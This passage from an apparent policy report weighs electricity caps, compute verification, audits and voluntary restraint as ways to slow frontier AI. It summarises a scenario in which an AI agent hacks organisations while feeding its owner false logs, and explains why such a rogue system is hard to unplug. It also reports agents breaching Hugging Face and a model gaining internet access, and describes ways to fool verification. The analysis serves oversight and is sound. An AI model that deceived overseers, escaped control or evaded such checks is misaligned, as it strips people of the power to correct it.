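The freeze would cut annual growth in effective compute from about 13-fold to sixfold. Because these gains compound, a thousandfold increase would take about 3.9 years instead of 2.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, the freeze would remove between a fifth and a third of the growth, rather than half.

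GeekPark's estimate of a twofold gain from chips is probably too high. It is derived from the gap between growth in training compute and growth in training power, but some of that gap comes from longer runs, which add compute without drawing more power. In the comparison of the H100 and Blackwell, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold over a whole generation. If chips improved 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year under a freeze. The freeze would then hold AI back considerably more than GeekPark expects.

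Some of the planned sites would never have opened anyway. Companies have asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, about five times its peak load, but most of the requests are speculative. Money is also short. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. They think slower building would push developers towards useful applications. If investors lose confidence, construction may slow regardless of the moratoria, and it could resume when funding returns.

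### On-site power

A limit applied through the public grid does not bind a company with its own power station. The climate writer McKibben, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, describes how developers have begun installing gas turbines beside their data centres because utilities cannot add capacity fast enough. A company backed by Rick Perry, a former US energy secretary, plans a complex with its own four nuclear reactors and three gas plants, according to *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026).

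Governments can still restrict companies that generate power on site, because a gas plant needs a pipeline and an air permit. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office refused a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45 GW site, and the Texas freeze covered air permits as well as grid connections. A power cap could cover all the electricity a site uses, whatever its source, but the electricity regulator would need new authority to meter private generators.

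### Building somewhere else

Builders already play towns, counties and states off against one another, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. They may also be able to build on federal land, where public infrastructure is generally exempt from local zoning, as the institute notes in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. A president who wanted more data centres could therefore offer sites that a town's ban does not cover.

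A national limit would send data-centre builders abroad, much as carbon prices can drive out factories. Some governments would welcome them. The European Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to *Big tech/big threat* (2026), a critique of the plan by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels. Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026) describes restrictions in other places, but those places have not coordinated them.

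The Sanders bill tries to block this route by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to include government approval of AI products before release and measures to share the profits. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, so the ban would cut off most of America's allies. The ban would work as long as American companies design nearly all the best chips, but it would give the allies a strong reason to buy or develop other chips.

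### Shifting power from customers to training

A developer with a fixed supply of electricity can still speed up its research by serving fewer customers. GeekPark cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that inference would take about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. If the industry reversed that split, it could double the compute used for training without using more electricity.

A single frontier developer would gain less by moving compute from customers to research. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers use 19% of the company's compute and capabilities research uses 64%. Moving all of the customers' share to research would give the company only 30% more research compute, and it would lose its income. It would do better to outbid hospitals, banks and online shops for space in other data centres. A cap on total electricity could therefore burden ordinary users before it slowed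 the companies it was aimed at, unless it came with a limit on research compute.

### Exemptions and softer rules

Governments that want investment are often willing to relax limits on data centres. Germany, for example, plans to weaken its energy-efficiency requirements for them. In *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (2026), Leonard Burtscher accuses the government of giving in to the big technology companies, and notes that it announced closer cooperation with Nvidia the same week.

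In July, President Trump announced that more than 200 governors, utilities, data-centre developers and others had promised to protect households from rising electricity costs. This Ratepayer Protection Pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism (Worland, 2026, *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI*). Such a pledge may calm voters without restricting how much power AI companies use.

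### Why nobody can quickly pull the plug

In the United States, officials could not quickly disconnect a company that broke an electricity limit. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examined how the authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. It concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

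Grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing, according to the summary of Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). Officials would probably have to go to court. Even after a disconnection, backup generators could keep the site running, as they did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection.

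The Brown researchers treat disconnecting the power as the last of six steps. The first five are monitoring, revoking the system's passwords and network access, shutting down the model, having the operator shut the building, and forcing internet companies to cut it off. In their example, an AI agent hacks hundreds of organisations from rented servers while feeding its owner false logs. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so the agent could be in any of many small buildings, and officials would have to find the right one before cutting its power.

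A cap would be easier to enforce in one respect. A company that exceeded its allowance would have directors and bank accounts, so a court could order it to stop and punish it for refusing. But a 1 GW site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a few days, probably before a judge had heard the case. Congress could authorize an agency in advance to order disconnections, but Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals deal with who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. To enforce a cap, the agency would also need authority over the generators.

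Refusing a new grid connection is much simpler than cutting off an existing one. Large sites take years to build and cannot open without permits, so regulators get advance notice, as the naval powers did from shipyards. An electricity limit is therefore much better at preventing future growth than at stopping a breach already under way.

### Rules made for bills and emissions

Most of what is needed to enforce an electricity limit already exists. Utilities meter their customers, regulators approve connections, and towns and states decide on land, water and tax breaks. Inspectors could also use power consumption to look for undeclared sites. No other proposed limit on AI has won as many votes. Rike and Buchanan cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice.

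Those voters were mostly not asking for weaker AI models. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among their concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found anger over utility costs and pollution. A developer could address most of these concerns and still train any model it liked. For example, Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, wants new data centres to pay the full cost of their electricity and use only old industrial land, and a rich AI company could accept both conditions.

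Environmental rules can work against a limit on capability. An emissions rule would allow unlimited training on solar or nuclear power. An efficiency rule makes companies get more computing out of each megawatt, so the stricter German standards that Burtscher wants could increase the computing that a fixed supply supports. Reporting rules can also be incomplete. Those in the EU's AI Act did not address the electricity that models use in inference, according to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), which proposed reading the law more broadly to include it. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, argue that governments still have to hold the companies themselves to account.

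A freeze on new sites also protects companies that already have large ones, and it narrows the American lead over any country that keeps building. Supporters who want cheaper electricity may not mind these effects, but those who want a common limit on frontier developers would need a cap on each company's total electricity use, including rented capacity, power it generates itself and use abroad.

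That cap would also have to shrink as chips and algorithms improved. If chips became twice as efficient each year, the cap would have to halve annually to hold computing constant. If algorithms also improved sixfold each year, it would have to fall to a twelfth of its level annually to hold effective compute constant. A company allowed 1 GW today would then be allowed about 83 MW after one year and 7 MW after two, and no utility or local council plans on that timescale. The government could instead forbid upgrades, as the Sanders bill would, but it would then have to check which chips each meter supplied, which is most of the work of enforcing a cap on chips.

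## How compliance could be checked

Inspectors checking a compute cap would have to confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners report, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem this way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and conclude that states could eventually check it in six largely independent ways. They also warn that many of the tools do not exist yet or have never been tested against someone determined to cheat.

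Most of this work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. Under its design, each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short number that identifies the model without revealing it. The company would keep a record of each large training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips, ask the company which run each fingerprint came from, and repeat short parts of the training to check the answer. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors could sample from all of them.

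Large runs would be easy to find by checking chips' logs because they leave traces on so many chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. If a company with 500,000 chips used that many for a secret run, inspectors who read the logs of 45 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run. The main weakness is that the owner, which may be a hostile government, has the chip for years and could tamper with its log.

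### Counting chips from the factory

A registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip from manufacture to destruction. Because so few firms make advanced chips, most of this information already exists in production logs, invoices and export licences. A regulator could compare the number of chips a manufacturer sold with the number its customers declared, and look for any undeclared chips.

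Software can help keep the locations up to date. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such software, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. These checks can show that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it is in.

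Chips sold before the registry opens are harder to find. Rapid growth helps a little, because if world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about 9% of computing power in two years. But a registry that ignored existing chips would still miss about 44 million H100-equivalents, the world total implied by the earlier count of very large sites.

Companies would object less to a registry than to most other checks, but rivals could use it to see how much compute each company had and when more was due to arrive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that the company can't share with the public. An inspectorate would therefore have to keep the entries confidential. No international registry exists yet, and the obstacles to creating one are more diplomatic than technical.

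### Finding large sites from outside

A site with 32,500 H100 chips draws about 45 megawatts, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. It therefore needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which are visible in commercial satellite images. Epoch AI counts the cooling units at large sites to estimate how much power the chips inside can use, then checks the estimate against building permits and company announcements. Utilities also know how much power each customer draws. Satellites can measure heat directly, but the thermal sensors on the Landsat satellites, whose data are free, have pixels 100 metres across, which is too coarse to pick out one warm building among many.

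Outsiders would see a gigawatt site under construction a year or more before its chips began running. They can monitor such sites without permission and without learning trade secrets, as American and Soviet analysts did when they counted missile silos.

Smaller sites are much harder to monitor. Thousands of ordinary data centres and factories draw tens of megawatts, and an analyst who finds one still has to work out whether it contains AI chips. About 73% of the world's AI compute is outside the very large sites, often in buildings shared with other tenants. Outsiders have also been poor at estimating how much computing goes into a model. Kaplan wrote in December that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images too weak to count as a separate method, so they treat them as a supplement to their six methods.

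### How many chips could be missing

A registry could be almost complete and still miss enough chips for a frontier training run. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, or some 4.4 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors accounted for 99% of it, the missing 1% would be 44,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 32,500 needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Those 32,500 are less than 0.1% of the world's total.

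Smuggling already happens on a larger scale than that. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody sees the trade directly. Many of these chips probably went to ordinary cloud companies in small batches, so the total is better evidence of how badly export controls track chips than of any secret project.

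China also makes its own chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each is rated at about four-fifths of an H100's speed, though Chinese developers have had trouble reaching that speed.

| Chips a registry might miss | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^26 FLOP they could do at once, each in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of China's AI compute | 44,000 | 1 |
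| Chips smuggled into China in 2024, middle estimate | Up to 140,000 | Up to 4 |
| Huawei's planned output of the 910C in 2026 | 480,000 | 14 |
| 1% of the world's AI compute | 440,000 | 13 |

The table gives upper limits because it assumes that each group of chips is in one place and wired together. Chinese production would also not count as undeclared if China joined the agreement and let inspectors into its factories. Beijing has a good reason to refuse, because American export controls target the same factories and an inspector who counted the chips coming out would also learn how well the controls were working.

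If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, in two years a secret project will need only about 900 H100s to match a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today. A site of that size draws about 1.3 megawatts, which would be very hard to notice from outside. It would also be smaller than anything Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to find.

MIRI's draft treaty faces this difficulty from the start because its cap is much lower, at 10^24 FLOP. About 325 H100s could reach that total in 90 days, using as much power as a few hundred homes. The draft would therefore require even small clusters to be registered and their chips moved into monitored facilities, and it would rely on intelligence agencies to find the rest. Its writers believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that new methods of developing AI could undermine it.

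### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors at a declared site can compare serial numbers with the registry, read the power meter and trace the cables. The cabling can help show whether the site is equipped for big training runs, which need very fast links among thousands of chips, whereas a site that only runs models for customers can use slower ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, as they do in nuclear plants and banks, with the right to question employees and examine research projects. It compares an unapproved training run under such a system to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing.

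Inspectors would probably learn less by walking around a data center than they would at an airfield. They can see whether an aircraft is parked or on a runway, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, they would have to examine the software, which is what companies most want to protect.

An inspector can also see how a site is guarded and where its power comes in, so the United States and China would each worry that the other's inspectors were planning sabotage or theft. The same trade-off between transparency and security has prevented many arms-control agreements. Inspections would be easier to arrange within one country, because the inspectors would work for the company's own government. Other industries are already inspected in these ways, but no government has inspectors who routinely count AI chips or check how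 their owners use them.

### What declared chips are doing

Baker and colleagues' six methods deal mostly with this question. The researchers drew on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews, and looked for methods that would work even if one state was determined to deceive the others.

| Method | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A signed record of the software and data each chip used | A state may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
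| Network taps | A copy of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total computing, to compare with the declared total | The analysis is unfinished and probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistle-blower programmes | Reports from people who know of a breach | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
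| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Findings from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check them |

Some chip security features are already common because companies use them against hackers. "Secure boot" stops a chip from running software without an approved signature. "Confidential computing" encrypts data while the chip works on it and can issue a signed statement of what software is running. A treaty would need much stronger versions, because they would have to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, and perhaps by the government of the country where it was made, as well as by outside hackers.

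Network taps and sensors could be fitted to chips already in use. Inspectors would test a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen pieces of it on their own machines. Suppose a company divides its record of a run into 10,000 pieces and has falsified 2% of them. If inspectors repeat 150, they have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece, and the check uses 1.5% of the original computing. They would still need a reliable way to tell a false piece from a true one, and Baker and colleagues describe records designed to fool such tests as an unsolved problem.

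Inspectors must also check that the declared work accounts for all of the computing. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s should complete about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. If the company declares only 3.9 × 10^25, about 10^25 FLOP is unaccounted for. But utilisation varies with the task. If inspectors could estimate it only to within 10% of its true value, a gap of nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP would look normal. The research list therefore also includes finding a better way to predict how much computing a given cluster should deliver on a given task.

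To protect secrets, both sides could inspect the tap and the machines that analyse its data, seal them, and let only the verdict leave the building, so that no model weights or code would reach the rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, also explores possible ways to check large-scale work without exposing sensitive information. Neither group had a finished system. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress.

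They also worry that, even if a system works, a government could use its equipment to steal secrets, stifle innovation or gather power for itself. A chip that sends reports to an inspector might also accept a shutdown command, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### The Dean–Larsen audit

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal is the most detailed plan for checking a cap on the research share. It calls for fortnightly disclosure, backed by an outside auditor, and relies on the workload log described earlier, which would record different details for each kind of work.

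| Kind of work | Who the log names | What else it records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The owner of the job | The code, the datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account | The model, the amount of data, the conversation if the company keeps it, and whether it feeds into training |
| The company's own use of its models | The user's access key | The model, the amount of data, the conversation if kept, and any research jobs launched |
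| Monitoring for misuse | The owner of the job | The model, the amount of data, and the work it monitors |

The links between jobs matter when AI agents start much of a company's work. If an agent launches an experiment that launches ten more, the auditor can follow the links back to the person or agent that began the chain. Some customers' contracts require the company to store none of their conversations, so the auditor has to work without that text.

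AI systems and human reviewers would work together to classify computing jobs. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This would include experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training models, and running a model to help with any of these. A separate category would cover idle chips, such as spares and those in machines under repair or new racks not yet in use, so that a company's figures could add up to the number of chips it owns.

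The company would publish the split along with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios and an estimate of its errors, including any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 research projects it had classed as non-capabilities, chosen at random but weighted by the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute classed as non-capabilities actually went to capabilities, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the true figure was 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but close to 100% over a year of 26 reports. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassified project from its description.

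Dean and Larsen propose that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework required by California's SB 53, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as their financial reports. They think a legal duty would make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully for their own protection. It would not stop executives willing to lie, or a group of employees who deceived management.

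Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies much more reason to distort their figures. Its main weaknesses are that a company could misclassify capabilities work or fail to declare outside compute. They estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead them. That figure is a forecast, because nobody has yet tried the audit on a company under a binding cap.

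Whether 6% is good enough depends on the cap, because a tight cap would need a much more accurate audit than a loose one. If the figure means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might be using 26%. That is nearly a third more than it should use, but still far below the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example without a cap. With Lifland and colleagues' limit of about 5%, the same error would let a company use more than twice its allowance.

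Rivals could use the published split to estimate how much effort a company was putting into new models, but not to learn its methods. The auditor would see far more, including code, datasets and the names of unreleased models, so companies would have to trust the auditor as they trust a firm that audits their accounts.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has already let outsiders examine some of this information. On 15 October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

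In its most relevant study, METR examined whether Anthropic was developing AI faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on both stages of training, the compute used in each, test scores for unreleased models and the company's forecasts for a future model, according to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

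The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that outsiders could not have found alone. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

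METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the doubling in the speed of progress. An inspector who watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs could therefore have missed it.

Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold the company back. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

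By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from a lighter review published two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have vetoed the whole review. That review relied only on the company's internal risk report. An evaluator with greater access can report more, including more that the company wants to hide. This may not matter much for a cap, since rivals need a trustworthy verdict more than the evidence.

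More importantly, Anthropic could withdraw a question. METR had also planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A cap on research compute would require the same check. Anthropic now says it plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor its compute allocation. A binding cap would have to deny the company the right to cancel such checks.

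Evaluators also have to stay independent of the companies that control their access. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free computing credit. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. An official inspectorate with legal powers would be at less risk of losing access, but would have to compete for the same small pool of experts.

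### Interviews and whistle-blowers

People who work on a secret project can reveal it even if every machine is disguised. Baker and colleagues consider whistle-blower programmes and interviews their most readily available methods, because neither needs new technology. Interviewers can question staff separately and compare their answers with one another and with the logs. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse them.

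Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them will report it that year is 64% if 50 people know and 98% if 200 know. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because people on a secret project can see what happens to those who talk. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of it, had existed for about 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after his defection.

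A breach by an American company would probably come out sooner, since employees can change jobs, talk to reporters and hire lawyers. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. It might not protect someone who reported that an employer had broken a voluntary agreement with other companies, so such an agreement would need its own protections. Confidential reports to inspectors would expose fewer trade secrets than reports to a newspaper.

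Whistle-blowing may become less reliable as AI takes over research. A frontier project that once needed hundreds of engineers may need only a few dozen people to direct its AI agents, and those people are likely to be senior and well paid. Records of the agents' work would then matter more than testimony, which is another reason to log the links between computing jobs.

### Detection time and training time

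In the earlier examples, the threat of retaliation deterred cheating only if a breach was detected within six months when there were two developers, or within one month when there were six close rivals. Detection methods differ widely in speed, and the times below are rough estimates.

| Check | When it would probably reveal a breach |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | During construction, a year or more before the chips start work |
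| A stocktake of registered chips | At the next count, perhaps within three months |
| A fortnightly disclosure | Within two weeks, plus the time the auditor needs |
| Outside evaluators | After weeks or months; METR's study took 11 weeks |
| Chip logs and network taps | Within days, once working versions exist |
| Whistle-blowers | At any time, or never |

A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a month on 100,000 H100s, so reports every two weeks from a declared site of that size should reveal it before it ends. A 1 GW site could finish the same run in four days, before the next report was due.

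A finished training run does not immediately give a company a decisive lead, because the company still has to test the model and put it to work. If the cap is on the share of compute used for research, the gain from a breach builds up more gradually. If progress is proportional to research compute, a company that uses two-thirds of its compute for research instead of 20% gains about 33 days on its rivals in the first two weeks. If the auditor needs another two weeks to confirm the breach, the lead grows to 65 days. Those four weeks would only just meet the one-month deadline, and a dispute over how to classify a few projects could easily take longer.

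The largest declared sites therefore need inspectors present at all times. This is feasible because there are only about 60 such sites, so posting 20 resident inspectors at each would take about 1,200 people. Until network taps are ready, the inspectors could at least ask about any sudden change in what thousands of chips were doing, and stay until they had an answer.

Resident inspectors would not help find an undeclared site. Intelligence agencies would have to find the building, or someone who worked there, before the hidden cluster finished a training run, which might take three months. They took far longer than that to discover the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme.

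## Whether companies can restrain themselves by agreement

AI developers can slow down without a treaty or inspectors, and in 2026 some of them briefly did. Six companies also signed the same safety promises at the White House. These steps burden companies much less than a compute cap would, and any company can still reverse the ones it has taken. An agreement strong enough to slow the whole industry might also be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back.

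### The employees' letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July with more than 1,200 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

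Not everyone who signed wanted AI to advance more slowly than it does now. Dean Ball, a signatory quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expected progress to accelerate and wanted to slow it temporarily to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A freeze on chips at today's level would be far stricter than the slowdown he wanted.

OpenAI endorsed the letter in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The company expected the world might someday need to pace AI and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

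### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had by then already paused its own training once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July breach of Hugging Face by its agents had forced it to do so, Axios reported. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

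OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its best models during the September pause. No rival is known to have stopped at the same time. But a company whose models are escaping from their test environment has good reason to stop whatever its rivals do. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model that seemed to be working properly while its competitors continued.

### Amodei's three steps

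Between OpenAI's August and September pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei was worried by the way OpenAI's agents had worked together in the July attack, some sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
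2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting evaluators in. This exposed it to awkward findings, such as METR's judgement that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, but did not require it to train any less. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

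### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set dates for the commitments.

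| What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them hacking other systems | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator to do its own checks | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports | Board reviews in January 2027 |

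The January dates come partly from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Accord leaves open whether the commitments will later become law.

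None of the four commitments limits compute, electricity or the pace of research. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable. It calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

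A company can hire an auditor without falling behind its rivals, so the Accord doesn't test whether companies would restrain themselves when doing so would set them back. It could still make a later cap easier to enforce. If all six meet the deadlines, companies that had no outside auditor will have one, and regulators could have that auditor check compute. But the companies choose their own auditors, which a binding cap should not allow.

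### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This time Anthropic was making concessions its rivals might exploit. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, which delayed some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others.

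Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up nearly half its lead. But the chips can keep running while pretraining is delayed. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the compute for later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Even an honest delay could shift compute to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers the more dangerous stage.

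Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a federal law, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

No rival is known to have matched either step by early December. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed common limits on pretraining loss that month, but a company that proposes a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the others accept. Constantin reported that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap.

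Amodei calls his theory of how unilateral restraint could spread a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This could well work for publishing safety research or admitting evaluators, where a company gains staff and loses little. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up six weeks in a close race, since the rival gains most by using those weeks to catch up. Amodei also concedes that a company that stays ahead has more influence over the others but speeds up the field.

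### How much time a waiting period buys

Olle Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, finds the 14 days almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between full self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that point by 84 days.

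Häggström recognises that even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, going without it for 14 days sets them back only a little over two days. The table gives the total delay over six generations under different assumptions.

| Wait for each model | If research stops | If the new model would double the speed of research | If it would add 20% |
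|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 90 days |

Under the last assumption, even the longest waiting period proposed for the law would delay the sixth generation by only three months. A waiting period is therefore a weak substitute for a cap if the aim is to slow progress.

A delay could do more good by giving people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Sixty to 90 days is a sensible length for this. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days). An evaluator could run prepared tests in 14 days, but would have little time to investigate any strange results.

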